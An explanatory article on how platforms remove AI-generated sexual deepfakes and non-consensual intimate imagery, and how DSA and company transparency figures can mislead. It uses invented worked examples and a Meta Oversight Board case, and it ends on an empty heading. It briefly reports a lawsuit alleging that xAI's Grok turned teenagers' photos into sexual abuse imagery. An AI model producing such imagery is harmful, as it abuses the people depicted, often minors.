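# What transparency reports show about how platforms remove AI-generated sexual abuse imagery

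## How platforms remove sexual deepfakes, and what they must report

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable adult that someone shares without that person's consent. These may be real photographs or images made or altered with AI. Synthetic sexual imagery, which newspapers mostly call deepfakes, is the AI-made kind, in which someone has used software to make a real person appear nude or to put a real face on another body. If the person shown is under 18, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal almost everywhere and which platforms report through separate channels.

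Many online platforms regularly publish transparency reports, which count the reports they received and the content they removed. Some laws require this. Readers use these figures to learn how quickly platforms remove abusive images, how much lawful content they remove along with them, and whether to trust the company's account. But each figure covers only one step in a longer process, and most published totals combine AI-made images with real ones.

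### From upload to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a man copies a colleague's holiday photo, runs it through a "nudify" app and posts the result on a large social network that operates in the EU.

Large platforms scan uploads automatically. One technique is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files already known to be abusive. StopNCII.org, a free tool that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, collects hashes from adults who fear or suffer this kind of abuse. According to its *FAQ*, the tool accepts deepfakes, computes the hash on the person's own device and sends only the hash to participating companies. A platform that checks hashes in real time can stop an upload before anyone sees it, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, but only if somebody has already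 hashed the image.

Nobody has hashed this image, and the colleague does not know it exists, which leaves only the classifier to detect it. A classifier is a program that estimates whether a picture shows nudity or sex, but it cannot tell whether the woman in the picture agreed to it. A network that allows adult nudity may therefore leave the image up. If the platform had caught it, the case would have counted as an own-initiative removal, meaning one that no outside report prompted. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms to publish the number of such measures, sorted by type of violation and detection method. An image that the scan misses does not appear in any count.

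Two days later a friend sends the colleague a link, and she files a notice, a report from outside the platform that asks it to act on a specific item. The DSA requires the notice form to let her give the exact web address, her reasons for thinking the image illegal, her name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Platforms must publish how many notices they received, by type of alleged illegality, and how many came from trusted flaggers, organisations that an EU state has approved and whose notices get priority. Because the total counts notices, it may rise by forty more if forty friends also report the post, even though there is still only one image.

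A moderator or a program then reviews the notice. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett compared the reporting forms and NCII policies of seven major platforms and found that the dominant ones keep a reported image visible during the review. They favour presumptive removal, in which the platform takes the image down first and checks the report afterwards. This would spare victims the wait, but it would also hide any lawful picture reported by mistake or out of spite until the check was finished. Under the DSA, platforms must report the median time they took to act on notices and the number of notices they processed by automated means.

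If the moderator upholds the notice, the platform removes the image and must send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement says what the platform did, whether a notice or its own search led to the decision, whether automation played a part, and which law or house rule the image broke. Copies go into the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection that the Commission has run since September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These statements can easily omit that an image was AI-generated, because Article 17 of the DSA, which lists what they must contain, does not require platforms to include it. A moderator can validly cite a general rule against nudity. Any more specific label depends on the Commission's reporting templates and on how carefully the platform fills them in.

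By now other users have saved the image and reposted it. The platform can hash the original and look for matches, but the DSA rules out any general duty to monitor what users post, so much of this searching is voluntary. A platform that searches in good faith does not lose its legal protection by doing so. According to the *FAQ*, cropping an image, adding filters or clipping a video can prevent a match. Most encrypted messaging can't be searched this way. The participating company also checks each match against its own policies, so not every match is removed. Each copy that the platform takes down this way counts as an own-initiative removal. The colleague's single notice could therefore appear in the annual figures as one removal after notice and 300 on the platform's own initiative, and a reader who sees only the total of 301 cannot tell how many women were depicted.

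The uploader has at least six months to complain about the removal, and the colleague would have had the same right if the platform had refused her notice. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, and software may not make it alone. Whoever loses can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to a court. Platforms must publish the number of complaints, the median time they took to decide them and the number of decisions they reversed. The number of reversals is closer to a count of mistakes than most published figures are, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested.

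### Three kinds of liability rule

How much a platform does to remove sexual deepfakes, and how much of that work it documents, depends a good deal on what it risks by doing nothing.

Platforms in the United States have long faced little legal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) that their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. Congress passed it after courts had held services liable for posts they missed because they had removed others, according to judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. A separate clause protects good-faith decisions to take objectionable material down. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* lists exceptions that include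 federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims, but none is written for a victim's civil suit over NCII. Having warned the platform does not help the victim either. In *Doe v. X Corp.*, a man alleged that a stranger had copied his commercial pornography to X and that he had told the company he did not consent. A federal judge in Texas still held that Section 230 barred his claim, in a February 2026 order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (But No XX)* (2026). The images were real, and the judge also rejected the claim because the statute the man sued under excludes most commercial pornography, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how a deepfake victim would fare.

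Some limits of Section 230 matter more now that platforms' owners also run image generators. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the section gives companies a defence against liability but doesn't make them immune from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground must generally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. This affects thousands of cases, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The judges also repeated that services remain liable for content they create themselves. It is unclear whether a company "creates" an image that its chatbot generates at a user's request. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photos of them into CSAM. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as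 a possible test of how far Section 230 reaches.

Under EU law, a hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal content as long as it does not know about it. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to keep that protection. The principle predates the DSA, as *Platform responsibility in the European Union* draws the same contrast between Section 230 and the EU's older e-commerce directive. The DSA adds that a notice gives a host knowledge when a diligent host could see from it, without detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The colleague's notice probably qualifies if it states plainly that the picture is a fake of her and that she never agreed to it. US copyright law has a similar safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability if it acts when notified, but only for copyright claims. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section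 512 of Title 17* warns that a person who appears in a photo but did not take it usually cannot use the procedure. Neither law defines "expeditiously" in hours, and for copyright, what counts as expeditious varies with the type and size of the service.

In much of Southeast Asia, the law or the regulator sets a deadline for removal, often counted in hours. A platform that misses it risks a fine, the loss of its operating licence or a block on its whole service, depending on the country. The United States sets a deadline for NCII alone, giving platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request. Outsiders can check a fixed deadline more easily than a requirement to act "expeditiously", and companies that face one have good reason to keep careful records of how quickly they act, but less reason to record how accurately. A moderator who is unsure with an hour left will find it safer to remove the content,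 because platforms are penalised for late removals and seldom for wrong ones.

### The measures

The removal rate is the share of reported items that the platform took down. A low rate may result from lax enforcement or, just as easily, from many mistaken reports.

Time to action is the time from a stated starting point to the platform's decision, so the result depends on the starting point. Suppose the colleague's image went up at 9 a.m. on Monday, a classifier put it in a queue at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, her notice arrived at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and a moderator removed it at 3 p.m. that day. The platform could correctly report 54 hours from upload, 30 from detection or 6 from notice. The 54 hours matter most to the colleague, but the law usually counts from the notice. A median describes only the middle case, so it can hide long delays. If a platform handles 51 notices in an hour each and leaves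 49 for a month, its median is one hour.

Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Recall is the share of violating content that the platform caught. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a moderator who removes anything doubtful will catch more abuse but also remove more legitimate images, such as holiday photos. Over-removal is the removal of content that broke neither the law nor the platform's rules. In recall, "violating content" can mean either the violating items that people reported or all those on the platform, and nobody has a list of the latter.

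### An invented example

In this invented example, a platform receives 1,000 notices about sexual deepfakes, each about a different image, and 600 of the notices are valid. The platform removes 500 images, 450 of them in response to valid notices. It has therefore wrongly removed 50 images and left up 150 that it should have removed. Of the 50 users whose lawful images were removed, ten appeal, and all ten win.

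| What the platform could publish | Calculation | Result | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported images removed (removal rate) | 500 of 1,000 | 50% | How many notices were valid |
| Removals that were right (precision) | 450 of 500 | 90% | The 150 abusive images still up |
| Valid notices that led to removal (recall among reported images) | 450 of 600 | 75% | The 50 wrong removals |
| Decisions that were right | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | Which kind of error was more common |
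| Removals that survived appeal | 490 of 500 | 98% | The 40 wrong removals that nobody contested |

A press office would cite the 98%, or perhaps the 90%. A victims' group could reply, also accurately, that a quarter of valid notices did not lead to removal, and a free-speech group that one removal in ten was a mistake. Over-removal can also be measured as the share of images reported without good grounds that the platform took down, which was 50 of 400, or 12.5%.

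Only the first and last rows come directly from the platform's logs. The others depend on the figure of 600, which the platform does not know. Its records show that it accepted 500 notices and rejected 500, and it treats each decision as correct unless an appeal overturns it. To estimate the figure, someone, preferably from outside the team that made the decisions, has to review a sample of them, including refusals. Article 15 of the DSA requires indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate for automated tools, but it does not specify how to measure either.

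### Why total removals do not measure abuse

Even a perfect audit of those 1,000 notices would cover only reported images. If the platform also hosted 1,400 deepfakes that went unreported because the people in them hadn't seen them, it removed 450 of 2,000 deepfakes. Its recall would then be 22.5%, not 75%, but its records would be the same.

The same gap makes removal totals unreliable for tracking abuse over time. For example, users might post 10,000 such images in one year, of which the platform finds 2,000. If they post 5,000 the next year and a better classifier finds 3,000, removals rise by half even though the number of images posted has halved. Totals also rise when a company widens its rules, makes its reporting form easier to find, or starts to count every repost of the same picture, and they fall when it lays off moderators.

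Figures from outside the platforms have a similar weakness. The two million images in the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* are ones that people have sought to protect. StopNCII.org invites people to hash pictures they only fear someone will share, so an unknown number of them may never have appeared online.

Transparency reports seldom state how many files were checked, so readers cannot calculate how often abuse imagery was found. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against CSAM, does publish this number for a hash-matching service meant for smaller companies. According to IWF's *Image Intercept*, the service compared 12,607,541 images and videos with its list in 2025 and found 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one file in 770. That is the frequency of already known CSAM among the files that companies chose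 to check. A newly generated image would be counted among the files checked but not among the matches. To estimate how common synthetic sexual imagery is, a platform would need people to examine a random sample of what its users see, including content nobody had complained about.

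## What companies count in their own reports

Companies choose most of the categories in their worldwide reports, and few have chosen one for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A faked sexual picture of a colleague posted on Facebook, Snapchat or Tumblr would be counted, if at all, in a total for nudity or "sexual content", along with pornography that adults posted of themselves. EU law requires separate reports with their own categories.

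### Which total a deepfake falls into

Harlan and colleagues read the transparency reports of the seven platforms whose reporting forms they compared: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab published their white paper in 2026. Between February and May of that year, the team used the walkthrough method, in which a researcher goes through an app screen by screen, as a user would, and records the wording, the steps and the replies. The method works well for menus and forms, but it can't show how long a platform takes to handle a real victim's report. For figures, the team relied on what the companies had published. The paper discloses that Crockett, its third author, advises technology companies and StopNCII.org.

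Of the seven, only X and Reddit clearly separate NCII from other sexual content. TikTok's nearest category is "Adult Sexual and Physical Abuse". According to Harlan and colleagues, Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them, about 68,000.

X's *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024, the latest available when Harlan and colleagues wrote, lists 51,449 account suspensions for non-consensual nudity and 143,813 posts that X "removed or labeled". Labeled posts can stay online, so the number of removals is unknown. X received 76,392 reports in this category, about half the number of posts it acted on, so either it found many of the posts itself or some reports covered several posts.

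Microsoft was not among the seven, but it also reports NCII on a separate line. Its *Digital Safety Content Report* for 2025 lists 1,086 requests to remove NCII, and the company acted on 723 of them (66.57%). These figures combine the Bing search engine with services such as OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox. On Bing, acting on a request can mean removing a link from search results while the image stays on the site that hosts it.

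Reddit's half-year count is more than a hundred times Microsoft's count for a full year, but this is weak evidence of where the abuse is worse. Reddit's reporting menu has "Non-consensual intimate media" as a top-level choice, whereas Microsoft counts formal requests for removal. Facebook and Instagram users have to look for NCII under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content". Repeat reports also raise the totals. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, in which 41% of people who had reported such abuse had done so more than three times to get an answer. Some companies remove duplicates, as X did before counting 1,323 complaints in *India ITR Dec 2025* (2025), its monthly report on complaints from India.

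It is less clear where Meta counts NCII. Harlan and colleagues write that Meta buries it within "Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity", a category in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But Meta bans NCII under a different policy, on adult sexual exploitation, and states on its nudity page that the figures leave out its "separate policy on the promotion of sexual assault, violence or exploitation". If that is the same policy, as it appears to be, the published total includes deepfakes that moderators remove as ordinary nudity but not those they correctly identify as NCII, so better moderation would lower the figure.

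Snap, the company behind Snapchat, acted on "Sexual Content" 5,795,869 times in the second half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its count of incoming reports leaves out those sent by email or through its support site. Snap estimates that these make up under 1% of the volume, but it received more than 22 million reports in the app, so they could still number about 220,000. A victim without a Snapchat account has to use the web form, so her report is probably left out.

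Tumblr's *Government Information Requests*, which also covers users' notices and appeals, sorts notices from the EU about illegal content into 13 types, none of which is NCII. In the second half of 2025, seven notices concerned "sexually explicit material", seven privacy and twelve harassment. A notice about a deepfake could have gone under any of these three types.

None of these companies separates AI-made images from real ones. Microsoft's policy expressly covers both, but the company reports its 1,086 requests as a single total. This may be partly because of the reporting forms. Snapchat's menu offers "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which doesn't describe a victim who never took any. Microsoft has since added options for real and AI-generated images to its form, according to its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (May 2026), so it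 could publish the split in future. Meta does publish one figure that concerns AI alone, but it counts advertisements for AI tools rather than images of victims. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps between November 2025 and January 2026.

| Company and period | Own line for NCII? | AI-made images separate? | Counts | Speed figure, and when the clock starts | Errors or reinstatements |
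|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, first half of 2026 | No | No | Nudity at 0.07–0.08% prevalence on Facebook | None for nudity | About 91% of enforcement correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, all subjects together |
| Snap, second half of 2025 | No | No | 5,795,869 actions over "Sexual Content" | Median of 1 minute, from detection or receipt of a report | 3,316 reinstatements from 126,791 appeals against account locks over sexual content |
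| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | No | 1,086 requests, 723 acted on | None | None for NCII |
| X, second half of 2024 | Yes | No | 76,392 reports; 143,813 posts removed or labelled; 51,449 suspensions | None in its enforcement table | No count, only a warning that the data may include false positives |
| Reddit, first half of 2025 | Yes | No | 137,536 reports, 49.7% acted on | Harlan and colleagues cite none | Harlan and colleagues cite none |
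| Tumblr, second half of 2025 | No | No | 7 EU notices about "sexually explicit material" | Median hours to answer an EU notice or act on it | 3,488 user appeals approved (42%), all subjects together |

A percentage in a transparency report may not measure what its label suggests. Snap's column headed "% of the Total Reports Enforced by Snap" gives 61.8% for sexual content. This is the share of Snap's enforcement actions that concerned sexual content, or 4,238,019 of the 6,858,386 actions it took on reports of any kind. The other rows follow the same pattern, and the column adds up to 100. A reader would take the 61.8% as the share of sexual content reports that led to removal, but Snap received 8,246,730 such reports, so it took action on 51.4% of them.

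### Error rates

Meta has published two very different measures of its enforcement errors. In March 2026, it said wrong removals were under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A few months later, it reported "enforcement precision" of about 91% on Facebook, which means that roughly nine in a hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. The first figure divides mistakes by everything users posted, nearly all of which was never likely to be removed, and even 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The second divides correct actions by all actions, which makes it more useful for judging over-removal. But it covers all of Meta's rules together, and precision for sexual deepfakes could be much higher or lower.

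Harlan and colleagues question Meta's accuracy on nudity in particular. They write that in the last quarter of 2025, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's actions over adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta later restored 750,000 of these items. The published numbers don't give a success rate for appeals, even though 750,000 is 84% of 894,000. Meta's count of restored content includes items it put back after finding the mistake itself, so some of the 750,000 may never have been appealed. Meta also reported that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a short time that quarter, but it didn't name the kind of content affected. The restorations still show that Meta wrongly removed a lot of material.

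Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules, can also change because of how Meta measures it. On Instagram the figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. On Facebook it fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence, so the new method could explain some of the fall.

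### "Proactive" and "within 24 hours"

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that a company found before anyone reported it. Meta publishes one for nudity. Microsoft gives a similar figure for CSAM and related content on its hosted services, where automated tools detected 99.73% of what it acted on in 2025. The calculation leaves out everything that nobody found, so the figure is not the share of all abuse that Microsoft catches.

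A platform's proactive rate, the share of removed images that it found before anyone reported them, can be high even when many sexual deepfakes stay online. For example, a hypothetical platform hosts 2,000 of them. Its classifier finds and removes 900 within an hour of upload. Victims report another 300, and the platform removes 100 of these after ten days and ignores the rest. Of its 1,000 removals, 90% were proactive, yet half of the deepfakes are still online. If the platform ignored every victim's report, its proactive rate would rise to 100%. If it removed all 300 reported images, the rate would drop to 75%.

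The share "removed within 24 hours" has the same flaw, since it is also usually a share of removals. If the 24 hours start at upload, the invented platform scores 90%. It would score 100% if it ignored every victim and 75% if it helped all of them at its usual pace. The figure leaves out the 200 images that the platform refused to remove. It would also fall if the platform started searching its archive for old copies of known images, because each copy may have been online for months. Starting the 24 hours at the report instead avoids that drop, but then the figure leaves out the months the image was online before the report.

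Differences in proactive rates between companies often reflect the kind of service. By Snap's figures, about 27% of its actions against sexual content began with automated detection and the rest with reports. The 99.73% rate is much higher, but companies have long lists of hashes for known CSAM, and much of what people keep in OneDrive has no audience that could report it. Adult deepfakes are harder to detect automatically because a classifier cannot judge whether the person shown consented. A company could detect nearly all the nudity on its service proactively and still depend on reports to find almost every deepfake.

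Snap's median of one minute is the most impressive speed in the table. It excludes any time the image was online before Snap detected it or received a report. It also excludes reports that Snap rejected, because it measures the time to take enforcement action. Snap attributes the short times to better prioritisation and automated technology. A minute is believable for an obviously pornographic picture on a service that bans pornography. The median is less informative for a deepfake victim, because the decision in her case may depend on whether the picture is of her and whether she agreed to it.

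Victims cannot easily check such claims. None of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues examined gave people who reported NCII a clear timeline. TikTok and X hide reported content from the feed of the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else, so it can look to that person as if the platform removed it.

### StopNCII and the image nobody has hashed

StopNCII.org's figure of two million protected images doesn't measure how many copies platforms found or removed, or how many people the images show. One person may submit dozens of images, and a screenshot or an AI-altered version of an image can need its own hash, according to Harlan and colleagues. The programme also accepts hashes from partner platforms and victim support organisations. Meta has announced that it will contribute hashes of the NCII it removes, so the database could grow quickly even if the amount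 of abuse doesn't change.

The number of matches would be more informative, but the companies that match images have published little about it. Microsoft began a pilot in Bing in September 2024 that compares search images with StopNCII's hashes, and in May 2026 it extended the matching to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox. Its NCII figures for 2025 cover only the 1,086 requests and don't count the images that Bing removed through matching that year. Harlan and colleagues recommend that companies publish these removals next to the number of reports and check for mistaken matches.

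Hash matching can't stop the first copy of a new deepfake, because a nudify app produces a new picture whose hash isn't in any database yet. Hashing her holiday photo beforehand wouldn't have helped the colleague in the hypothetical case, because matching tolerates only small changes to a picture and the fake shows a different body. Once she finds the fake, she can hash it so that participating platforms can block further copies. But the man can then generate another version from the same photo, and Harlan and colleagues warn that perpetrators do this when they notice that a victim is getting images removed.

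*Comment on Meta's Oversight Board on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* proposes matching faces instead of files. People could register their facial features, and the platform would flag pictures that use their likeness. Skeadas, Amos and colleagues wrote the comment for the Integrity Institute, whose members have worked in content moderation at large platforms. They acknowledge that victims would have to submit to facial recognition, which makes more false matches for some marginalised groups. They also advise against relying on software that detects AI-generated images, because they think it makes too many errors at Meta's scale. Without either method, platforms would depend on reports from people who recognise the victim to find new images.

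### The Instagram video

An Instagram user reported a video, apparently AI-generated, that impersonated a friend. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes the video as showing a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta left it up, and the user appealed to the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

Skeadas and colleagues write that several people reported the video as a non-consensual AI impersonation, that one of them appealed, and that no report ever reached a human reviewer. They wrote this in a comment to the Board before it decided, in which they argued for mandatory human review, so it is an advocate's account and not the Board's finding. *Consent at the Centre*, by WITNESS, a human-rights group that also commented on the case, supports part of their account. It confirms that Meta judged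 the video under its nudity policy, found no violation and only restricted it to adults. However, WITNESS describes the reports as complaints about pornography, not impersonation. The difference matters because a complaint about pornography leads to a check for nudity, and this video showed hardly any.

Meta's policy against NCII would have been hard to apply too. Harlan and colleagues list what Meta accepts as evidence of missing consent: a vengeful context such as a hostile caption, an independent source such as a police record, or a report from the person shown or someone with the same name. A report from a friend is not on the list. The picture must also show nudity or sexual acts.

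On 23 June 2026, more than four months after taking the case, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision and required the company to remove the video. The Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) calls for stronger protection for people who are not public figures. It recommends that Meta treat signs of an AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as evidence that the person did not consent, let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them, and add a separate category for such impersonations to its reporting and appeal forms. Engadget reported that, at the time, only residents of Texas and Florida could use a form that listed deepfake intimate imagery as a reason. Elsewhere, then, Meta was not collecting the label it would need to count deepfakes separately.

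The case would have barely affected Meta's statistics. Precision measures wrong enforcement, but the error here was leaving a video up. Prevalence depends on reviewers recognising violations, and Meta had not recognised this one. The appeals figure covers only content that Meta acted against, so it excludes complaints from people who wanted a video removed. Meta's nudity measures also omit the number of incoming reports, so outsiders can't work out how many lead to a removal. If Meta treats an age restriction as an action, the video may even have been counted as successful enforcement.

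One case can't show how often this happens, and the Board selects cases that raise wider problems. But in an earlier, similar Board case about an AI-generated nude, Meta's system automatically closed a user's report after 48 hours, according to Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes*.

In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, its published response to the Board's recommendations, Meta says it is assessing whether a separate reporting category is feasible. It objects to letting trusted friends report on someone's behalf because it cannot yet verify at scale who is entitled to do so, and because people could make false claims against pictures that adults had shared willingly. The risk of over-removal is real, and the Board's suggestion of designated accounts would reduce it only for people who had named someone in advance. Bell (2026) reports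 in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board went further in September, asking Meta to prioritize AI content that users report.

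## The EU's removal database and standard reports

Article 6 of the EU's DSA protects a platform that acts promptly once it knows of illegal content. A host risks criminal liability only if it actually knew of the illegal content, but it can be liable for damages if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent, which a clear notice would normally supply. If a host loses this protection, a court decides its liability under ordinary national law, and the victim may still lose.

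National law also determines whether the image is illegal. Shultz complains in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, a post for the European Digital Media Observatory, that the 27 member states have 27 different sets of rules on deepfake pornography. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women will narrow the differences by requiring every member state to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, but states have until June 2027 to comply. Until then, a platform that wanted to treat every such image as illegal would have to work out which country's law applied. Most platforms rely on their own rules instead, which affects nearly every EU figure on removals.

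### When an intimate image is also personal data

The safe harbour became less certain on 2 December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice decided a case against Russmedia, the operator of a Romanian classified-ads site. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an ad on the site that falsely presented a woman as selling sex, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would probably have been quick enough under the hosting rule alone, but other websites had already copied it.

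The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines a controller as someone who decides why and how personal data is used. The GDPR gives special protection to data about a person's sex life, and the Court applied that protection even though the advertisement was false. An operator like Russmedia must identify advertisements containing such data before they go online and check that the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take technical steps to stop other sites from copying the advertisement. If it breaches these duties, it cannot use the hosting safe harbour as a defence.

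The judgment interpreted the older e-commerce directive, but the DSA kept that directive's hosting rule almost unchanged and did not change the GDPR. A sexual deepfake of a recognisable woman is personal data, and it seems to count as data about her sex life for the same reason the false advertisement did. If the ruling covers social networks, the colleague in the hypothetical case could claim damages even though the network removed the image six hours after her notice, because the network should have checked the image before it appeared.

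It is unclear whether the ruling reaches that far. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company reuse advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Many social networks have similar terms, but they handle vastly more uploads, and a court may see a post differently from an advertisement. A wide reading would also suppress some lawful speech, because a network that had to confirm consent before publishing any nude picture would probably refuse many that adults wanted to share. It would complicate the statistics too, because an image refused at upload receives no notice and spends no time online, so better prevention would not appear as faster removal.

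### One record per decision, one report per half-year

The DSA's reporting duties are separate from the safe harbour, so a platform that reports badly keeps its immunity but can be fined. For the largest platforms, the fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Online platforms must file their statements of reasons in the DSA Transparency Database "without undue delay", although the law exempts small firms. A company that only rents out server space must also send the uploader a statement when it removes something, but it does not have to file it. So if a victim gets a deepfake taken down by writing to the company that hosts the website, the database has no record of the removal.

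Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish a transparency report every six months, and others at least once a year. Each company chose its own format until the European Commission standardised the format, content and reporting periods for data from 1 July 2025. Companies published the first reports in the new format in February 2026, and most of the largest services published a second in August.

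A standard report is a set of spreadsheets. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish edition of its report for the second half of 2025, has eleven data files. One covers notices, two cover measures Snap took on its own initiative (for illegal content and for breaches of its terms), and others cover appeals, automated tools and staff. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, companies use the template to report figures by type of content, member state and month, and for notices they also report what they did and how long it took. The template has rows for AI-made material. In Samsung's *DSA Annual Transparency Report February 2026* (2026), row 3f is for non-consensual deepfakes of adults and row 9c is for CSAM "containing deepfake or similar technology".

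Platforms file a statement in the database only when they restrict something, so it has no record of the victims' notices they reject. The standard reports do count notices, so a removal rate can be calculated only from them. The database gives an upload date for every decision, whereas the reports measure time from the notice.

The European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that the standard reports and the database now use matching categories and keywords, so anyone can check a platform's reports against its database records. It also said that people could now "easily compare" the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as cyber violence.

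### Where a deepfake could appear in the database

Platforms fill in most of a statement of reasons by choosing from fixed lists. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical manual for platforms that file statements, sets out the lists and marks the required fields. The table applies them to the faked nude picture of the colleague, which she reported and the network removed.

| Field | Mandatory? | Choices that would fit her case |
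|---|---|---|
| Content type | Yes | "Image", "synthetic media" or both |
| Category | Yes | "Cyber violence", "cyber violence against women", "data protection and privacy violations" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" |
| Keyword | No | Non-consensual deepfake; the same against women; non-consensual intimate material; the same against women; nudity; adult sexual material |
| Legal ground | Yes | Illegal, or incompatible with the platform's terms |
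| Incompatible with the terms and also illegal | No | Yes or no |
| Source | Yes | User's notice, trusted flagger's notice, other notification, or the platform's own initiative |
| Dates of upload and decision | Yes | Monday and Wednesday |
| Date of notice | No such field | |

The content type is the only mandatory field that could identify a picture as AI-generated. "Synthetic media" appears in the same list as "image" and "video", so a moderator may reasonably tick only "image", although the form accepts several answers. The "synthetic media" label also covers non-sexual material, such as a cloned voice in a scam or a fake video of a politician.

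The keywords are more specific but optional. The deepfake keyword covers the non-consensual sharing of material made with "deepfake or similar technology using a third party's features". The definition does not mention sex, so it could include a fake advertisement in which a television presenter recommends a bad investment. To find sexual deepfakes, a reader would have to combine the keyword with others, such as nudity, that the platform may not have entered. Material aimed at women has its own version of the keyword. Searching for only one version misses some records, and adding the two totals double-counts any record for which a platform entered both.

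The keyword for deepfake CSAM is much clearer, since all CSAM is sexual. The Commission added it on 1 July 2025, when it revised the database to match the standard reports. It also dropped two categories, "non-consensual behaviour" and "pornography or sexualized content", added the two for cyber violence, and merged a keyword for image-based sexual abuse into the one for non-consensual image sharing. A chart of intimate-image removals that spans that date would therefore show a jump or a fall even if what platforms removed had not changed.

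### Counts and times under the deepfake keywords

The most obvious sources do not give a total for AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. The Commission's announcement of the standard reports gives no figures for deepfakes. The main study of the first reports, by three researchers in Pisa, counts decisions by broad category, not by keyword. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an analyst's public re-count of the database, gives monthly totals by platform, category, legal ground, source and use of automation, but also leaves out keywords. A practical reason for leaving them out is the size of the database, which holds billions of records in about four terabytes of daily files. Google Shopping's removals of product listings account for hundreds of millions of records a month.

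So any count of deepfakes has to come from the files. For the reports, this means opening every company's notice file and reading row 3f, its equivalent for women and row 9c. For the database, it means filtering the daily files by keyword. Both are possible, but they would count only the deepfakes that moderators had labeled as such. If a platform removed 1,000 sexual deepfakes and filed 900 of them as plain nudity, the count would be 100. A count of zero could mean that the platform had no deepfakes, missed them or filed them under another category.

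Response times are even harder to work out from the database, because it has no field for the date of the notice. For the colleague's image, it would show the two days from Monday to Wednesday, but not the six hours the network took to act after her notice. The database also records dates without hours, which is not precise enough to test a claim of removal within a day.

The times in the database can be misleading. On Pinterest, the median gap between the creation of a pin and the decision to restrict it was 372 days in the second half of 2025, which may largely reflect searches through old material. X recorded practically all of its decisions on the day the content appeared, which would make it the fastest platform in Europe by this measure. The Pisa researchers consider such speed implausible without automation, and X recorded that software had played no part. X may be entering the date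 of its decision as the creation date too.

The reports do count from the notice, but a median can still measure something trivial. In an older report on its EU moderation, covering April to September, X gave a median of zero hours for acknowledging removal orders from national authorities, because the acknowledgement is automatic. The median time to act on the orders was between 5.7 and 46.8 hours, depending on the country and subject. None of those orders concerned "non-consensual behaviour", the category then closest to intimate-image abuse. Authorities did send X 33 requests for information in that category, so they seem to have used their powers to identify uploaders and left removal to notices and X's own rules.

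### What happened when researchers compared the two systems

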